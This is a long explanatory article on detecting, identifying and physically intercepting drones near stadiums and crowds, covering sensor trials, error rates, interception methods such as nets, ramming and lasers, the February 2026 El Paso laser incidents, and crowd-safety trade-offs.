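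The trial did not specifically test drones that send no signal. Six of the seven multi-sensor systems included a radio detector, and the drones were ordinary models whose signals were in the detectors' libraries. INTERPOL says less common, home-built or modified drones might have produced different results.

### A standard test with secret scores

COURAGEOUS, an EU-funded project with INTERPOL as a partner, set out to replace one-off trials with a common test method. Its leader, Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, told Janes (2023) that several companies claimed to detect 90 or 95 per cent of drones, and that such claims were "worthless" without a standard test. The European standards body CEN published the method in October 2024 as *CWA 18150:2024*. Experts have agreed on this pre-standard, but it still needs more work to become a full standard.

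Three of the method's ten scenarios involve crowds: a stadium, an outdoor concert and a political rally. According to *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025), the project's account of its work, the test drone carries a GPS logger that records its true path. Each detection system saves its own tracks in a shared file format, and analysts compare them with the true path.

They then count time. The seconds in which the system correctly tracked the drone are true positives, the seconds in which it missed the drone are false negatives, and the seconds it spent tracking something else as a drone are false positives. Suppose a drone flies for 100 seconds. The system tracks it for 60 of them and spends another 20 seconds tracking a bird. Its precision, the share of its tracking that was right, is 60/80, or 75 per cent. Its recall, the share of the flight it covered, is 60/100, or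 60 per cent. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

This score is the same whether the system missed the first 40 seconds of the flight or the last 40. At a stadium, missing the first 40 would be much worse, so the method also includes response time and detection range. The analysts convert each result to a scale from 0 to 1, and the buyer decides how much weight each one gets.

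The project tried out the method in Greece, Belgium and Spain. The drones included home-built ones and could fly pre-programmed routes. Police pilots also flew routes that the companies did not know in advance. These flights were closer to a real intrusion than those in Oslo, although a pre-programmed drone may still transmit a signal.

The project withheld the scores because the tested products protect important sites. That is reasonable, since an attacker could learn from the scores which products to worry about. But a city that wants to buy equipment has a good test method without the results, so it has to run its own test or trust the manufacturers.

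The project published a survey of 144 products on the market. Of these, 64 per cent used radio monitoring, 55 per cent radar, 47 per cent ordinary cameras, 35 per cent thermal cameras and 10 per cent microphones. Just over half used a single technology, usually radar or radio monitoring, and radio monitoring misses drones that send no signal.

American government trials have produced even fewer public figures. In April 2025 the FAA (2025) tested detection equipment for two weeks near the ferry terminal at Cape May, New Jersey, using several large drones and more than 100 off-the-shelf ones. The drones flew only on weekdays and in daylight. According to Sensors and Systems' *FAA and ASSURE Announce UAS Detection Testing at Cape May Ferry Terminal* (2025), the trial covered systems that emit nothing themselves, which excludes radar. Magill reported that ASSURE, the group of universities running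 the trial for the FAA, would release its findings after analysing the data.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security, tested detection and mitigation systems at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in April 2026 and again in July. The FAA's notices, *TSA Counter Drone Testing* (2026) and *TSA cUAS Testing Support* (2026), describe the work but give no detection rates. Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results* reports that 62 per cent of the detection technologies and 33 per cent of the mitigation technologies completed the tests in another FAA programme, at five airports. These completion rates don't measure how well the technologies worked.

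### Radar among buildings and birds

Academic studies fill part of this gap, because researchers publish their error rates. Most of these studies test a prototype or software, not a product a city could buy.

Radar cross-section measures how visible an object is to radar, expressed as the area of an ideal reflector that would return the same echo. For a small quadcopter it can be as low as −23 decibels relative to one square metre, or 0.005 m², about the area of a playing card. *Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) cites tests by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority in which a standard airport radar could not reliably track such drones beyond 500 m. A drone flying at 15 m/s covers that distance in 33 seconds.

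Specialised drone radars detect drones better than airport radars, which are built for airliners. Adding power extends a radar's range only slowly, because the signal spreads out on the way to the drone and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. To double the distance at which it can detect the same drone, a radar needs 2⁴, or 16, times the power.

The radar must also tell the drone from a bird of the same size. According to *μDopplerTag* (2026), software needs a stronger echo to do this than to detect an object, which raises the risk of false alarms. An operator may therefore see a dot on the screen well before anyone can identify it.

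Buildings hide drones and reflect radar signals along several paths at once. In *Detection of sUAS in Urban Environments using Multi-Antenna Micro-Doppler Radar*, Liyanage, Kurukulasuriya and colleagues (2026) tried to use those reflections to detect the pattern that spinning rotor blades add to a radar echo, even when there is no direct line to the drone. Their radar was right 86 per cent of the time across five types of drone. The result shows that the idea works, but the radar transmits at 2.47 gigahertz, in the same band as Wi-Fi, so a stadium full of phones would be a much harder test.

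### Cameras by day and night

Ordinary cameras give the clearest pictures but need light. Thermal cameras record heat, so they also work at night, when many matches and concerts take place. For *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained seven versions of a common image-recognition program on thermal pictures of drones. Even the version that missed the fewest drones missed 42 per cent of them, and 37 per cent of its detections were false. A more cautious version missed 54 per cent, with only 3 per cent of its detections false, and its results depended heavily on what was behind the drone.

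| Background | Drones missed | Share of detections that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 12% | 1% |
| Sky | 22% | 3% |
| Mountains | 51% | 2% |
| Jungle | 58% | 1% |
| Buildings | 64% | 11% |
| Urban areas | 68% | 2% |

These rates apply to single video frames, and a drone appears in many frames, so the program has many chances to detect it. But the misses cluster where the drone is in front of trees or buildings, so a program that fails on one frame will probably fail on the next. The program also missed more drones when they were about as warm as their surroundings, 65 per cent against 38 per cent. For a stadium, the table is mainly useful for deciding where to put cameras, because a drone is much easier to detect against open sky than against a city.

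Drones that look small in the picture are also harder to find. The cautious version missed 71 per cent of those that took up less than 8 by 8 pixels. If a camera's picture is 640 pixels wide and covers 10 degrees, a drone 30 cm across is less than 8 pixels wide beyond about 140 m. Zooming in until the picture covers 1 degree extends this distance to about 1.4 km, but the camera would then need 360 views to cover the whole horizon. Ordinary cameras have the same limit. *SimD3* (2026) added birds to the training pictures, but the programs still failed on drones only a few pixels wide.

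### Microphones and crowd noise

Microphones work in the dark and can pick up a drone that is out of sight, but their range is short. Jekateryńczuk and Piotrowski (2025), in *Outdoor Microphone Range Tests and Spectral Analysis of UAV Acoustic Signatures*, put the noise of a hovering DJI Air 3 at about 66 decibels at one metre. Sound loses 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so at 100 metres the drone's noise is about 26 decibels, quieter than a whisper. Wind shortens the range further, though in strong wind a good windshield extended one microphone's range by 31 to 131 per cent, depending on the direction of the sound.

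Software can pick out the steady tones of a drone's propellers even when the drone sends no signal. *Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection* (2026) reports a test of such software on equal numbers of drone recordings and recordings of background noise, including city noise. The software detected every drone up to 100 m away, with false alarms on 10 per cent of the background recordings. Beyond 100 m it detected fewer. *Intelligent Counter-UAV Threat Detection Using Hierarchical Fuzzy Decision-Making and Sensor Fusion* gives the limit for detection by sound as about 300 m in good conditions. At 15 m/s, a drone covers 300 m in 20 seconds and 100 m in less than 7.

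Results from the battlefield look better but are hard to convert into a detection range in metres. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026) reports a score of 97.2 per cent for drones that sounded near or at medium distance and 93.8 per cent for distant ones. The score is the probability that the software rates a random recording with a drone as more suspicious than a random recording without one. People judged the distances by ear, so "distant" could mean a different range in each recording.

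None of these tests included a cheering crowd. *Modular Performance Analysis of a Cascaded TDM-MIMO FMCW Radar for Short-Range Counter-UAV Sensing* reports that even ordinary city noise can overwhelm microphones. A festival could place microphones on the approaches, away from the stage, but each would cover only a few hundred metres.

### How software combines the sensors

Each type of sensor fails in different conditions, so many systems use software to combine their data, which is called sensor fusion. The software first compares the times and directions of a radar echo and a sound picked up by a microphone to determine whether they come from the same object. It then often uses a Kalman filter, which predicts where the object will be a moment later, compares this with the new measurement, and corrects the track, giving more weight to the more reliable sensor. Other methods estimate the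 probability that the object is a drone and update it with each sensor report.

Newer systems use neural networks trained on simultaneous recordings from several sensors. The network can learn, for example, to rely less on the camera in fog. *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025) describes a network that combines radar and microphones outdoors. It did better than earlier methods. Noise badly affected the microphones when they were used without radar. The researchers have not yet tested the network at long range.

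### Why scores fall at a new site

A network's score depends on how similar the test data is to the training data. *EchoHawk* (Shulman, 2026) found an example in a widely used public collection of drone sounds, whose 1,332 drone files are short clips cut from only 257 continuous recordings. If the clips are split at random into training and test sets, neighbouring pieces of the same recording end up in both. The network can then score well by recognising the background noise or the particular drone, which will not help it detect a new drone somewhere else.

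When Shulman kept all the clips from each recording in either the training set or the test set, one program's detection rate fell from 93.7 to 87.5 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The share of missed drones therefore roughly doubled, from 6.3 to 12.5 per cent. The corrected rate still comes from the same collection of recordings, so it does not show how well the program would work beside a stadium.

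Changing the camera can hurt detection more than changing the place. In one comparison by Lenhard and colleagues, two thermal cameras filmed the same flights at the same sites. A program trained on the second camera's pictures scored 0.69 on them, where 1 is perfect, while one trained on the first camera's pictures scored 0.46 on the same pictures from the second camera. Switching the other way made almost no difference, so the loss could not have been predicted without testing. In the worst case, a program missed 54 per cent of the drones in its own collection and 99.9 per cent in another, which was filmed from a flying drone and showed heat in artificial colours.

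The choice of training pictures mattered more than the choice of program. A stadium can therefore gain more from recording training footage of its own surroundings, on its own cameras during a match day, than from buying the program with the best published score. INTERPOL also recommends testing equipment where it will be used. This is harder for a touring festival, which has a new site every week and a day or two to set up.

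### Two sensors and one alarm

Fusion also requires a choice about when to raise the alarm, and a simple calculation shows the effect of that choice. The program in Shulman's corrected test detects a drone in 87.5 per cent of one-second clips that contain one and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of clips that don't. Suppose, using figures invented for this example, that a radar beside it detects a drone in 90 per cent of the seconds when one is present and gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of the seconds when none is.

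If either sensor may raise the alarm, the system misses a drone only when both sensors miss it:

- Detection: 1 − (0.125 × 0.10) = 98.75 per cent
- False alarms: 1 − (0.95 × 0.98) = 6.9 per cent

If both must agree, the rates multiply directly:

- Detection: 0.875 × 0.90 = 78.75 per cent
- False alarms: 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1 per cent

Three hours, roughly the time from the start of a World Cup flight restriction to kick-off, contain 10,800 seconds.

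| Rule | Detection in any one second | False alarms in three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone alone | 87.5% | 540 |
| Radar alone | 90% | 216 |
| Either may raise the alarm | 98.75% | 745 |
| Both must agree | 78.75% | 11 |

The counts in the last column overstate how many false alarms an operator would deal with, because a lorry that sounds like a drone might trigger the alarm for 30 seconds and the operator would treat this as one event. The ratio between the rules is more informative. Requiring agreement removes nearly 99 per cent of the false alarms the looser rule produces, but the system then misses about one drone in five in any given second.

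All four results for the combined sensors assume independence, meaning that an error by one sensor makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. In practice, the same thing can cause errors in both. A helicopter is loud and reflects radar well, so it can set off both sensors, and a building can hide a drone from the radar and muffle its sound. If every false alarm from the radar coincided with one from the microphone, requiring both sensors to detect a drone would leave 216 false alarms in three hours instead of 11. If the microphone missed every drone that the radar missed, accepting a detection from either sensor would find only 90 per cent of drones, no better than radar alone.

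Waiting for two sensors to agree also shortens the warning. A radar may detect a drone 1.5 km away, but a microphone can detect it only within about 300 m. If the drone flies at 15 m/s, a system that waits for both loses 80 of the 100 seconds of warning. It makes more sense to let either sensor turn a camera towards the object automatically, and to alert a person only when the camera or the other sensor supports the first detection. The camera then has to recognise the drone, which is difficult when there are buildings behind it.

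### The hockey game in "Minor Spoon"

Even a correct alarm is useful only if someone knows how to respond. On 13 October 2025, officials and companies in Grand Forks, North Dakota, practised responding in a three-hour table-top exercise, in which people talk through an imagined emergency. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington nonprofit linked to the law firm Venable, organised it with Grand Sky, a business park for drone companies.

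In the fictional scenario, small commercial drones with explosives attacked people leaving a university hockey game in the town of Minor Spoon, killing several. Other drones cut the town's electricity and damaged the nearby air base. Local, state and federal officials, private companies, university staff and energy suppliers took part in the exercise. They formed four teams, one each for the air base, the electricity company, the university and the city government.

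The exercise had three rounds. The teams first received vague warnings of a possible attack, then had to respond to the attack, and finally start the recovery while further attacks were still possible. Within minutes of the attack, communications faltered and false information spread, according to Venable (2025).

The organisers' main finding was that, without detection, the teams could not tell whether a reported object was a drone, a bird or an ordinary aircraft, or whether a drone belonged to a hobbyist or an attacker. Nobody had a record of what normally flies over the town, so they could not say what was unusual. Participants were also confused about which detection methods the law allowed them to use, and Congress was still debating who should have the power to stop a drone.

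A record of normal traffic is easier to get than better sensors. Before the Oslo trial, the Norwegian police and the airport's owner monitored the surrounding airspace for three months to learn which drones flew there. The Grand Forks organisers want the FAA to map normal traffic and share the maps with state and local officials, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Simulated drone swarm attack reveals gaps in C-UAS detection and mitigation*. A map would help more at a stadium, where the delivery routes, police drones and flocks of birds are the same every week, than at a festival in a field that is empty for the rest of the year.

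Unmanned Airspace writes that, according to the organisers, the exercise "proved" that effective detection is vital. A table-top exercise cannot prove this, because nobody flew a drone or switched on a sensor, and the organisers had written the attack, including how little warning the teams received. Nor could it show how many drones a radar would have found, how long officers would have needed to reach the rink, or how a real crowd would have moved. Jennifer Daskal, one of the organisers, more modestly told the *Grand Forks Herald* that the exercise was "meant to spark ideas and discussion" (quoted in Venable's *Jen Daskal Featured in the Grand Forks Herald*, 2025).

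The participants' confusion about the law is better evidence because it was not scripted. They were people who would have to act in a real attack, and they would have had the same gaps in their knowledge at a real game that evening.

The same organisers held another, larger table-top exercise in Detroit in 2026, with more than 80 participants from the United States and Canada, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Five Lessons from a Cross Border Drone Attack Exercise*. To find out whether the people and the sensors work together, someone would have to fly a real drone towards an empty stadium without telling the operators when or from where, much as the police pilots did in the COURAGEOUS trials.

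## Physical interception above people: nets, interceptor drones and the El Paso laser

Once radar or a camera has found a radio-silent drone, someone still has to stop it. Mike Powell's company makes equipment that takes over drones through their radio link. In Breaking Defense's *Nets, jamming and ‘cyber scalpels’* (2024), he concedes that this is very hard, if not impossible, when the drone navigates by a map stored on board, because "there's nothing to break into."

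Defenders can still interfere with satellite navigation if the drone relies on it, but permission is hard to get. American military planners had to apply 30 to 45 days ahead for one test in October 2024, according to The War Zone's *Lasers, Microwaves, Missiles, Guns Not On The Table For Domestic Drone Defense*. The other option is physical force, using a net, a collision, a projectile, a laser or microwaves. These can all work however the drone steers, but the drone or its pieces must still come down somewhere.

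### Nets and tow lines

A net interceptor is a drone that flies up to the intruder and fires a net at it from close range. The net jams the propellers, and a line holds the captured drone beneath the interceptor. One manufacturer says its interceptor can tow about 5 kg. It carries a light drone away and brings a heavier one straight down under a parachute.

In October 2024, reporters at Fort Carson, an Army base in Colorado, watched an interceptor drone catch a small quadcopter that sensors had found hovering hundreds of yards away. Both aircraft floated to the ground a few minutes after the interceptor took off. World Cup planners chose this method because it drops no debris, but officials at the tournament expected to have only 90 seconds to respond. Another company had brought a drone that drops streamers to tangle propellers, but it wasn't tested because the target drone had broken down.

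Jason Mayes, who helps run counter-drone tests for Northern Command, told The War Zone that net-carrying interceptor drones work best against drones that fly slowly and steadily. Because an interceptor can't catch a faster drone by chasing it, makers also offer a guarding mode, in which the interceptor waits near the place it protects. This suits a fixed site such as a stadium, but it moves the catch closer to the crowd. Mayes said nets would be "a fantastic asset" for a base, but noted that the interceptor flies over people partly on its own, which makes it harder to get permission to use it.

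### Ramming

An interceptor can also ram the intruder. Breaking Defense's *With daily drone incursions over bases, NORTHCOM takes aim through Falcon Peak* (2025) describes a September 2025 demonstration on the Florida coast in which both aircraft fell to the ground. Ramming is simpler than netting, but two objects fall instead of one.

The interceptor is part of a kit that Northern Command can send to a base that needs help. The kit also includes a radar, cameras and jamming equipment, and costs up to $12 million. The command aims to deliver it within 24 hours, partly because it needs that time to coordinate with the FAA. A stadium could book such a kit weeks ahead, but a kit requested in response to a surprise attack would arrive too late. General Gregory Guillot, who heads the command, said that a base facing a surprise attack would first have to defend itself.

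The command certified the kit and its operators after an exercise at Minot Air Force Base, North Dakota, in October 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2026). SOFX's *NORTHCOM’s Only Counter-Drone Kit Defeated Drones Over Strategic Base* (2026) reports that the kit has since defeated small drones over an American base. This is weak evidence about collisions, because "defeated" covers jamming as well as ramming.

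Where the two aircraft meet depends mostly on how quickly someone launches the interceptor. Suppose a sensor at the stadium detects a drone at distance *D*, the drone approaches at speed *v*, and the interceptor takes off from the stadium after *t* seconds at speed *u*. They meet at this distance from the stadium:

distance = u × (D − v × t) / (u + v)

The table uses a first detection at 1.5 km and an interceptor flying at 20 m/s, a speed chosen for the example.

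| Time from detection to launch | Intruder at 15 m/s | Intruder at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 600 m | 240 m |
| 60 seconds | about 340 m | too late |
| 90 seconds | about 85 m | too late |

A team that used all of its 90 seconds to decide would hit the slower drone almost at the gates. The wreck would keep some of its forward speed as it fell. Without air resistance, a drone hit at a height of 100 m while flying at 15 m/s would fall for about 4.5 seconds and travel up to 68 m forward. Air resistance shortens that distance and wind can lengthen it. A drone hit 85 m from the stadium could therefore land within 20 m of it, or in the queue outside.

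### Shotguns and other projectiles

Gunfire reaches a drone faster than an interceptor does. A shotgun's spread of pellets makes a small moving target easier to hit, but the pellets lose speed quickly and are useful only over some tens of metres. A shooter beside the stands could therefore hit the drone only when it was almost overhead.

If the shooter aims high, the falling drone is a greater danger than the pellets because it is thousands of times heavier. A lead pellet of a tenth of a gram, falling at 25 m/s, carries about 0.03 joules, far too little to injure anyone seriously unless it hits an eye. A shot aimed low across a stadium is more dangerous, and a rifle bullet that misses can land kilometres away. With missiles, there is also a risk that the explosive warhead fails to go off in the air.

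Official attitudes have shifted quickly. In October 2024 Mayes said the military's cannon and explosive interceptors were "not appropriate for the homeland". A year later the Air Force displayed a drone fitted with a shotgun. By September 2026 shotguns had their own part in a Northern Command exercise at Yuma, Arizona (Vincent, 2026, *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*), where they were fired over open desert.

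### Lasers and microwaves

A laser heats one spot on the drone until the casing, a motor or the battery fails. The beam arrives almost instantly, so the defender doesn't have to predict where the drone will be, but the beam must stay on the same spot long enough to do damage. The Daily Herald reports that one model the Army has used near the Mexican border has a power of 20 kilowatts. Heating and melting a gram of aluminium takes about 1,000 joules, so a 20-kilowatt beam could melt at most about 20 grams a second, and less in practice because much of the energy never reaches the metal. If burning through took five seconds, a drone flying at 15 m/s would travel 75 m before it began to fall.

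The laser beam keeps going if it misses its target or burns through it. Mayes asked what it might do to aircraft, satellites or "hikers up on a hill". A stadium has the same problem at closer range, because a drone below the rim has spectators behind it.

High-power microwaves overload a drone's electronics. The beam is wider than a laser's, so aiming is easier and one pulse can affect several drones. It can also affect other electronics in its path, which at a stadium include phones, broadcast cameras and the security team's radios. Mayes said that using microwaves in a populated area could be a problem even if they didn't physically harm anyone. Altman adds that lasers and microwaves both have very short ranges and are hard to use in dense cities with low-flying aircraft.

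The Pentagon's counter-drone task force is testing both on several military bases. Its director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said in August 2026 that the science works but that the force still has to learn how to use the weapons in practice, according to DefenseScoop's *After back-to-back airspace blunders earlier this year* (2026).

### What Falcon Peak has shown

Most of the public evidence on low-debris interception in the United States comes from Falcon Peak, a series of exercises that Northern Command has run since October 2024. The organisers fly drones at a mock base, and companies and military units try to find and stop them. In 2025, soldiers from the 10th Special Forces Group flew the drones against equipment from about 16 partners, according to Stewart's *Falcon Peak highlights need to counter UAS threat*.

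| Exercise | Where | Physical means | What officials said about results |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Fort Carson, Colorado | Nets, streamers | Detection "pretty good", tracking "okay, not great", stopping drones "poor" |
| September 2025 | Eglin Air Force Base, Florida | Ramming, nets, a drone-mounted shotgun | Clear improvement in all three |
| September 2026 | Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona | Interceptor drones, shotguns | No figures |

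Guillot gave the verdicts on both 2024 and 2025. The 2024 one is more credible because he was criticising a programme he runs. He blamed the poor results partly on relying only on jamming and takeover, and made low-debris physical interception his focus for 2025. That year's exercise included hundreds of scenarios, some with drones that navigated without sending a signal. Asked about the most complex ones, Mayes said the companies were "successful in some, not successful in others".

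None of these accounts includes a success rate, and the command classified details of the electronic methods it tried in 2024. Even a published rate would be imprecise, because the companies at Yuma, of which there were at least 20, each had only 15 to 30 chances to intercept a drone. If a company succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 52 to 96 per cent. With 24 successes in 30, the range would be about 61 to 92 per cent.

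Northcom held its earlier counter-drone exercises on a mountain foothill, on a beach and in a desert. Brigadier General Jason Rueschhoff, the command's director of operations, said the next exercise would be the first in an urban setting and would concentrate on collateral damage, but he gave no city or date (Vincent, 2026, *Northcom's next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area*). Until that exercise takes place, the series provides little evidence about interception near a crowd.

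### How hard a falling drone hits

The energy of a falling drone is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 1 kg drone landing at 15 m/s carries about 113 joules, and a 2 kg drone landing at 20 m/s carries 400 joules. To reach those speeds, the drones must fall at least 11.5 m and 20 m respectively, and somewhat further in practice because air slows them.

American rules for flying drones over people set two injury limits. A drone in the stricter class must cause no worse injury than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds (15 joules). The limit for the next class is 25 foot-pounds (34 joules), and those drones may not fly over open-air crowds. European rules use 80 joules to the head as one limit for a class of light drones.

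| Falling drone | Energy | Compared with the 15-joule limit |
|---|---|---|
| 151 g at 15 m/s | 17 J | About the same |
| 250 g at 15 m/s | 28 J | About 2 times |
| 1 kg at 15 m/s | 113 J | 7.5 times |
| 2 kg at 20 m/s | 400 J | 27 times |

The table probably overstates the danger, because the limits are for rigid objects and a drone bends and breaks on impact. ASSURE, the university group that also ran the FAA's Cape May trial, concluded in 2017 that drones transfer less of their energy to a person than wood or metal of the same weight. If a quarter of the energy reached the person, the 1 kg drone would deliver 28 joules, between the two American limits, and the 2 kg drone would deliver 100 joules, well above both.

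The speed is uncertain too. A falling object stops accelerating when air resistance equals its weight, and its energy at that point is

energy = m² × g / (ρ × C)

where *m* is the mass, *g* is gravity, *ρ* is the density of air and *C* is the drag area, a measure of how much air the object catches. With a drag area of 0.07 m², a 1 kg drone never falls faster than about 15 m/s. If it tumbles edge-on and catches half as much air, the energy doubles to about 230 joules. Doubling the mass of a drone of the same shape quadruples the energy, so weight matters more than anything else a spectator could notice.

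A blow to the head is far worse than one to the shoulder, and neither limit separates safe impacts from deadly ones. The calculations also leave out sharp propellers and fire.

During the World Cup, a New York police drone fell onto the pavement in Brooklyn at about 9.40 p.m., when fans had gathered near the official fan zone to watch Panama play Croatia, and its battery caught fire. Nobody was hurt, and firefighters had secured the scene by 10.26 p.m., according to sUAS News' *Drone as first responder* (2026). The police blamed a malfunction. Skydio, the maker, said the flight logs contained no evidence of a safety malfunction that could have caused the fall.

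This drone model weighs roughly 2 kg. The height of the fall is not public, but from 10 m it would have landed with nearly 200 joules of energy. Spectators may also run from a burning battery, which is the same danger a loud interception poses.

Another drone of the same model had caught fire in May 2025 after landing on a police station roof. Skydio's chief executive attributed that fire to a worn battery connector. New York police recorded 2,595 drone operations in the first three months of 2026. At that pace they would have made some 12,000 flights between the two fires, or one known fire per 6,000 flights. The programme was growing, so the real number of flights was probably lower and the fire rate higher. Organisers who put police drones over a crowd to reduce another risk are accepting a small risk from the police drones themselves.

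### El Paso

In February 2026 federal agencies twice used a counter-drone laser in Texas without properly telling each other, and both times they appear to have fired at something harmless.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that includes the Border Patrol, had borrowed the laser from the Pentagon and was using it near Fort Bliss, an Army base next to El Paso's airport. The FAA was worried about passing aircraft and had arranged to discuss this with the Pentagon on 20 February. The Army went ahead without FAA approval, according to sources quoted by DW. An FAA lawyer had warned the other agencies for days that the FAA would close the airspace if the firing continued without coordination.

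On 9 February, CBP fired at an object it took for a drug cartel's drone. The object now appears to have been a Mylar party balloon, according to a US official cited in NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026). The Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the shot hit no target, though this may mean only that it hit no drone.

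Late the next evening the FAA ordered the airspace over the city closed for ten days, but reopened it after less than eight hours. Airlines cancelled 14 flights, and medical evacuation flights diverted to Las Cruces, New Mexico, about 45 miles (72 km) away. Mayor Renard Johnson complained that nobody had coordinated with the city, the airport or the hospitals. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed an incursion by a cartel drone. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, said that was not what Congress had been told.

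Two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso, used a laser to shoot down a small drone that seemed to threaten them. The drone belonged to CBP, which had not told the military task force on the border about the flight. The FAA extended its restrictions there for four months, according to Altman and Newdick (2026), *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*. AVweb's *Military Downs Customs and Border Protection Drone* reports that Pentagon officials maintained that the law requires them to coordinate with the FAA but not to get its approval. Even if they are right, the FAA needed to know about the firing in time to move aircraft.

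The laser evidently worked at Fort Hancock, but the people using it misidentified the target, even though they were in sparsely populated country and had no stadium to protect. Identification is harder at an event, where police drones, broadcasters' drones and many balloons share the sky. The Coast Guard's routine of looking up a drone's serial number also fails when the drone doesn't transmit one. Organisers can narrow the problem by requiring every authorised drone to broadcast its identity. An object that broadcasts nothing is then not one of theirs, though it may still be a balloon.

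In March the military and the FAA tested the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They fired it for several seconds at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767 and flew aircraft behind the targets to check the automatic cut-off. At one point the laser shut itself down, and the testers later found that it had detected an airliner miles away, approaching Albuquerque. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reports that the task force declined to release the resulting agreement.

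The FAA said in April that the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft. The FAA had been the main doubter, so its finding carries some weight, but the test concerned aircraft, not people on the ground. A cautious cut-off would also leave fewer chances to fire near busy airports, and several World Cup stadiums are close to one.

The laser went back into use at the border on 25 August. In less than two weeks it brought down 11 drones, and drone activity in the Rio Grande Valley fell by about 75 per cent, according to military officials cited in CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026). Officials had counted 27,000 drones near the whole border in the second half of 2024, about 150 a day, so if the laser caused the drop, it did so mainly by deterring pilots. Two weeks is too short to tell whether those pilots stopped flying or moved elsewhere. Smugglers who need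 their drones back are also easier to deter than someone who means to crash one.

### The choice facing a commander

CSIS notes that in a crowd there is nowhere to push the interception away from people. The commander has to weigh the harm the drone might do against the harm of bringing it down. In a simplified form, interception makes sense when

p × s × H > D

Here *p* is the chance that the drone is an attack, *s* is the chance that intercepting it prevents the harm, *H* is the number of people an attack would seriously hurt, and *D* is the number the falling wreckage would hurt. Suppose, using invented figures, that *H* is 50 and *s* is 80 per cent. In Homs, several drones killed or wounded hundreds of people.

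| Where the drone would come down | People hurt by the wreckage (assumed) | Chance of an attack needed to justify interception |
|---|---|---|
| Empty ground | 0.02 | 0.05% |
| Car park with some spectators | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| Packed stand | 1 | 2.5% |

The World Cup gives a rough idea of how likely an intruding drone is to be armed, before any other evidence is considered. None of the more than 700 seized drones was reported to carry a weapon, so the true share is unlikely to be above 3 in 700, or about 0.4 per cent. Under these assumptions, shooting down an ordinary intruder over a packed stand would be wrong. Doing so over empty ground would be reasonable if the share were anywhere near that limit.

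Officers' observations can change the answer. To raise the chance of an attack from 0.4 to 2.5 per cent, they need evidence that is about six times as likely with an attacker as with a hobbyist. A drone that flies straight at the stadium, transmits nothing and has something hanging under it could well meet that standard. Failure to detect a signal might not be enough on its own, because the radio receiver may have missed it.

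As a drone approaches the crowd, the commander can learn more about it, but bringing it down becomes more dangerous. At 600 m the commander knows little about the drone but can bring it down over a road or a car park, while at 85 m a camera may show what it is carrying but the wreckage may land on people. Waiting also adds a risk that the formula leaves out, since a hit on an armed drone does not always dispose of its explosives.

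Organisers can make the choice easier beforehand by keeping some ground around the stadium empty, agreeing how close an unidentified drone may come before the team acts, and settling who gives the order. On a military base the commander gives it, but in American cities the codified power for local officers took effect only on 1 July, in the middle of the tournament.

### Roofs, nets and where to put the crowd

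Passive barriers such as nets need no permission to interfere with an aircraft, and two American air bases have considered them for that reason. According to The War Zone, Langley in Virginia looked at hanging nets across the open ends of its aircraft shelters, and officials at Seymour Johnson in North Carolina cited the legal limits on stopping drones when they explored purely physical barriers.

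A net protects people from a falling drone by stopping it slowly. Stopping a 400-joule drone over one metre takes an average force of about 400 newtons, roughly the weight of 40 kg. If concrete stops the same drone within 5 cm, the average force is about 8,000 newtons. A fairly light net above a queue could therefore catch a drone that failed or that police had brought down. It would keep an armed drone farther from the people below but would not prevent an explosion.

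A solid roof protects a crowd better than a net, and Atlanta, Dallas and Houston all hosted their World Cup matches in stadiums with roofs that close. Many other stadiums cover some or all of the seats but leave the pitch open. A roof also shifts the risk to people queuing at the gates and walking to the station. Opening more gates earlier shortens those queues and costs much less than building anything.

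Moving the crowd after an alarm takes too long. British guidance on stadium safety assumes that about 82 people a minute can pass through each metre of exit width on level ground. That is 123 people per metre in 90 seconds, so emptying a stadium of 70,000 in that time would require about 570 metres of exits. Emptying it in eight minutes, a common planning figure for an ordinary departure, would require a little over 100 metres. Even a calm evacuation would leave most people in the stands or packed together at the gates when the drone arrived.

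A shorter move may be possible, such as spectators in the top rows stepping back under a roof or people at a fan festival moving away from the spot beneath a hovering drone. American stadiums already send people into covered concourses during thunderstorms, but they usually have many minutes to do it. With less than two minutes, keeping everyone seated is usually safer. But if a drone has already come down with a burning battery or a suspicious load, only the nearest sections need to leave, and there is time to direct them.

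Stopping play protects the players and lets the announcer give the crowd a reason to stay put before rumours start. But it also lets anyone with a $250 drone halt a match, and if this happens every few weeks, spectators may stop paying attention to the announcement.

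## DJI's geofencing: limits built into the drone itself

Geofencing can block a drone from taking off near an event, while nets, interceptors and radio equipment deal with one that is already nearby. DJI, which has about 70 per cent of the world's consumer drone market according to Paterson and Khalil, built such blocks into its drones for more than a decade. In January 2025 it replaced them with warnings in the United States.

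The change matters most for events that have no drone defence of their own. Officials told the Senate in July 2025 that the FBI could have protected around 90,000 special events a year but protected about 0.05 per cent of them, according to Claims Journal's *Increasing Drone Incidents Near US Airports, Stadiums Prompt Alarm, Officials Say* (2025). That is about 45 events. At most of the others, the drone maker's software was probably the only technical obstacle.

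### From blocks to warnings

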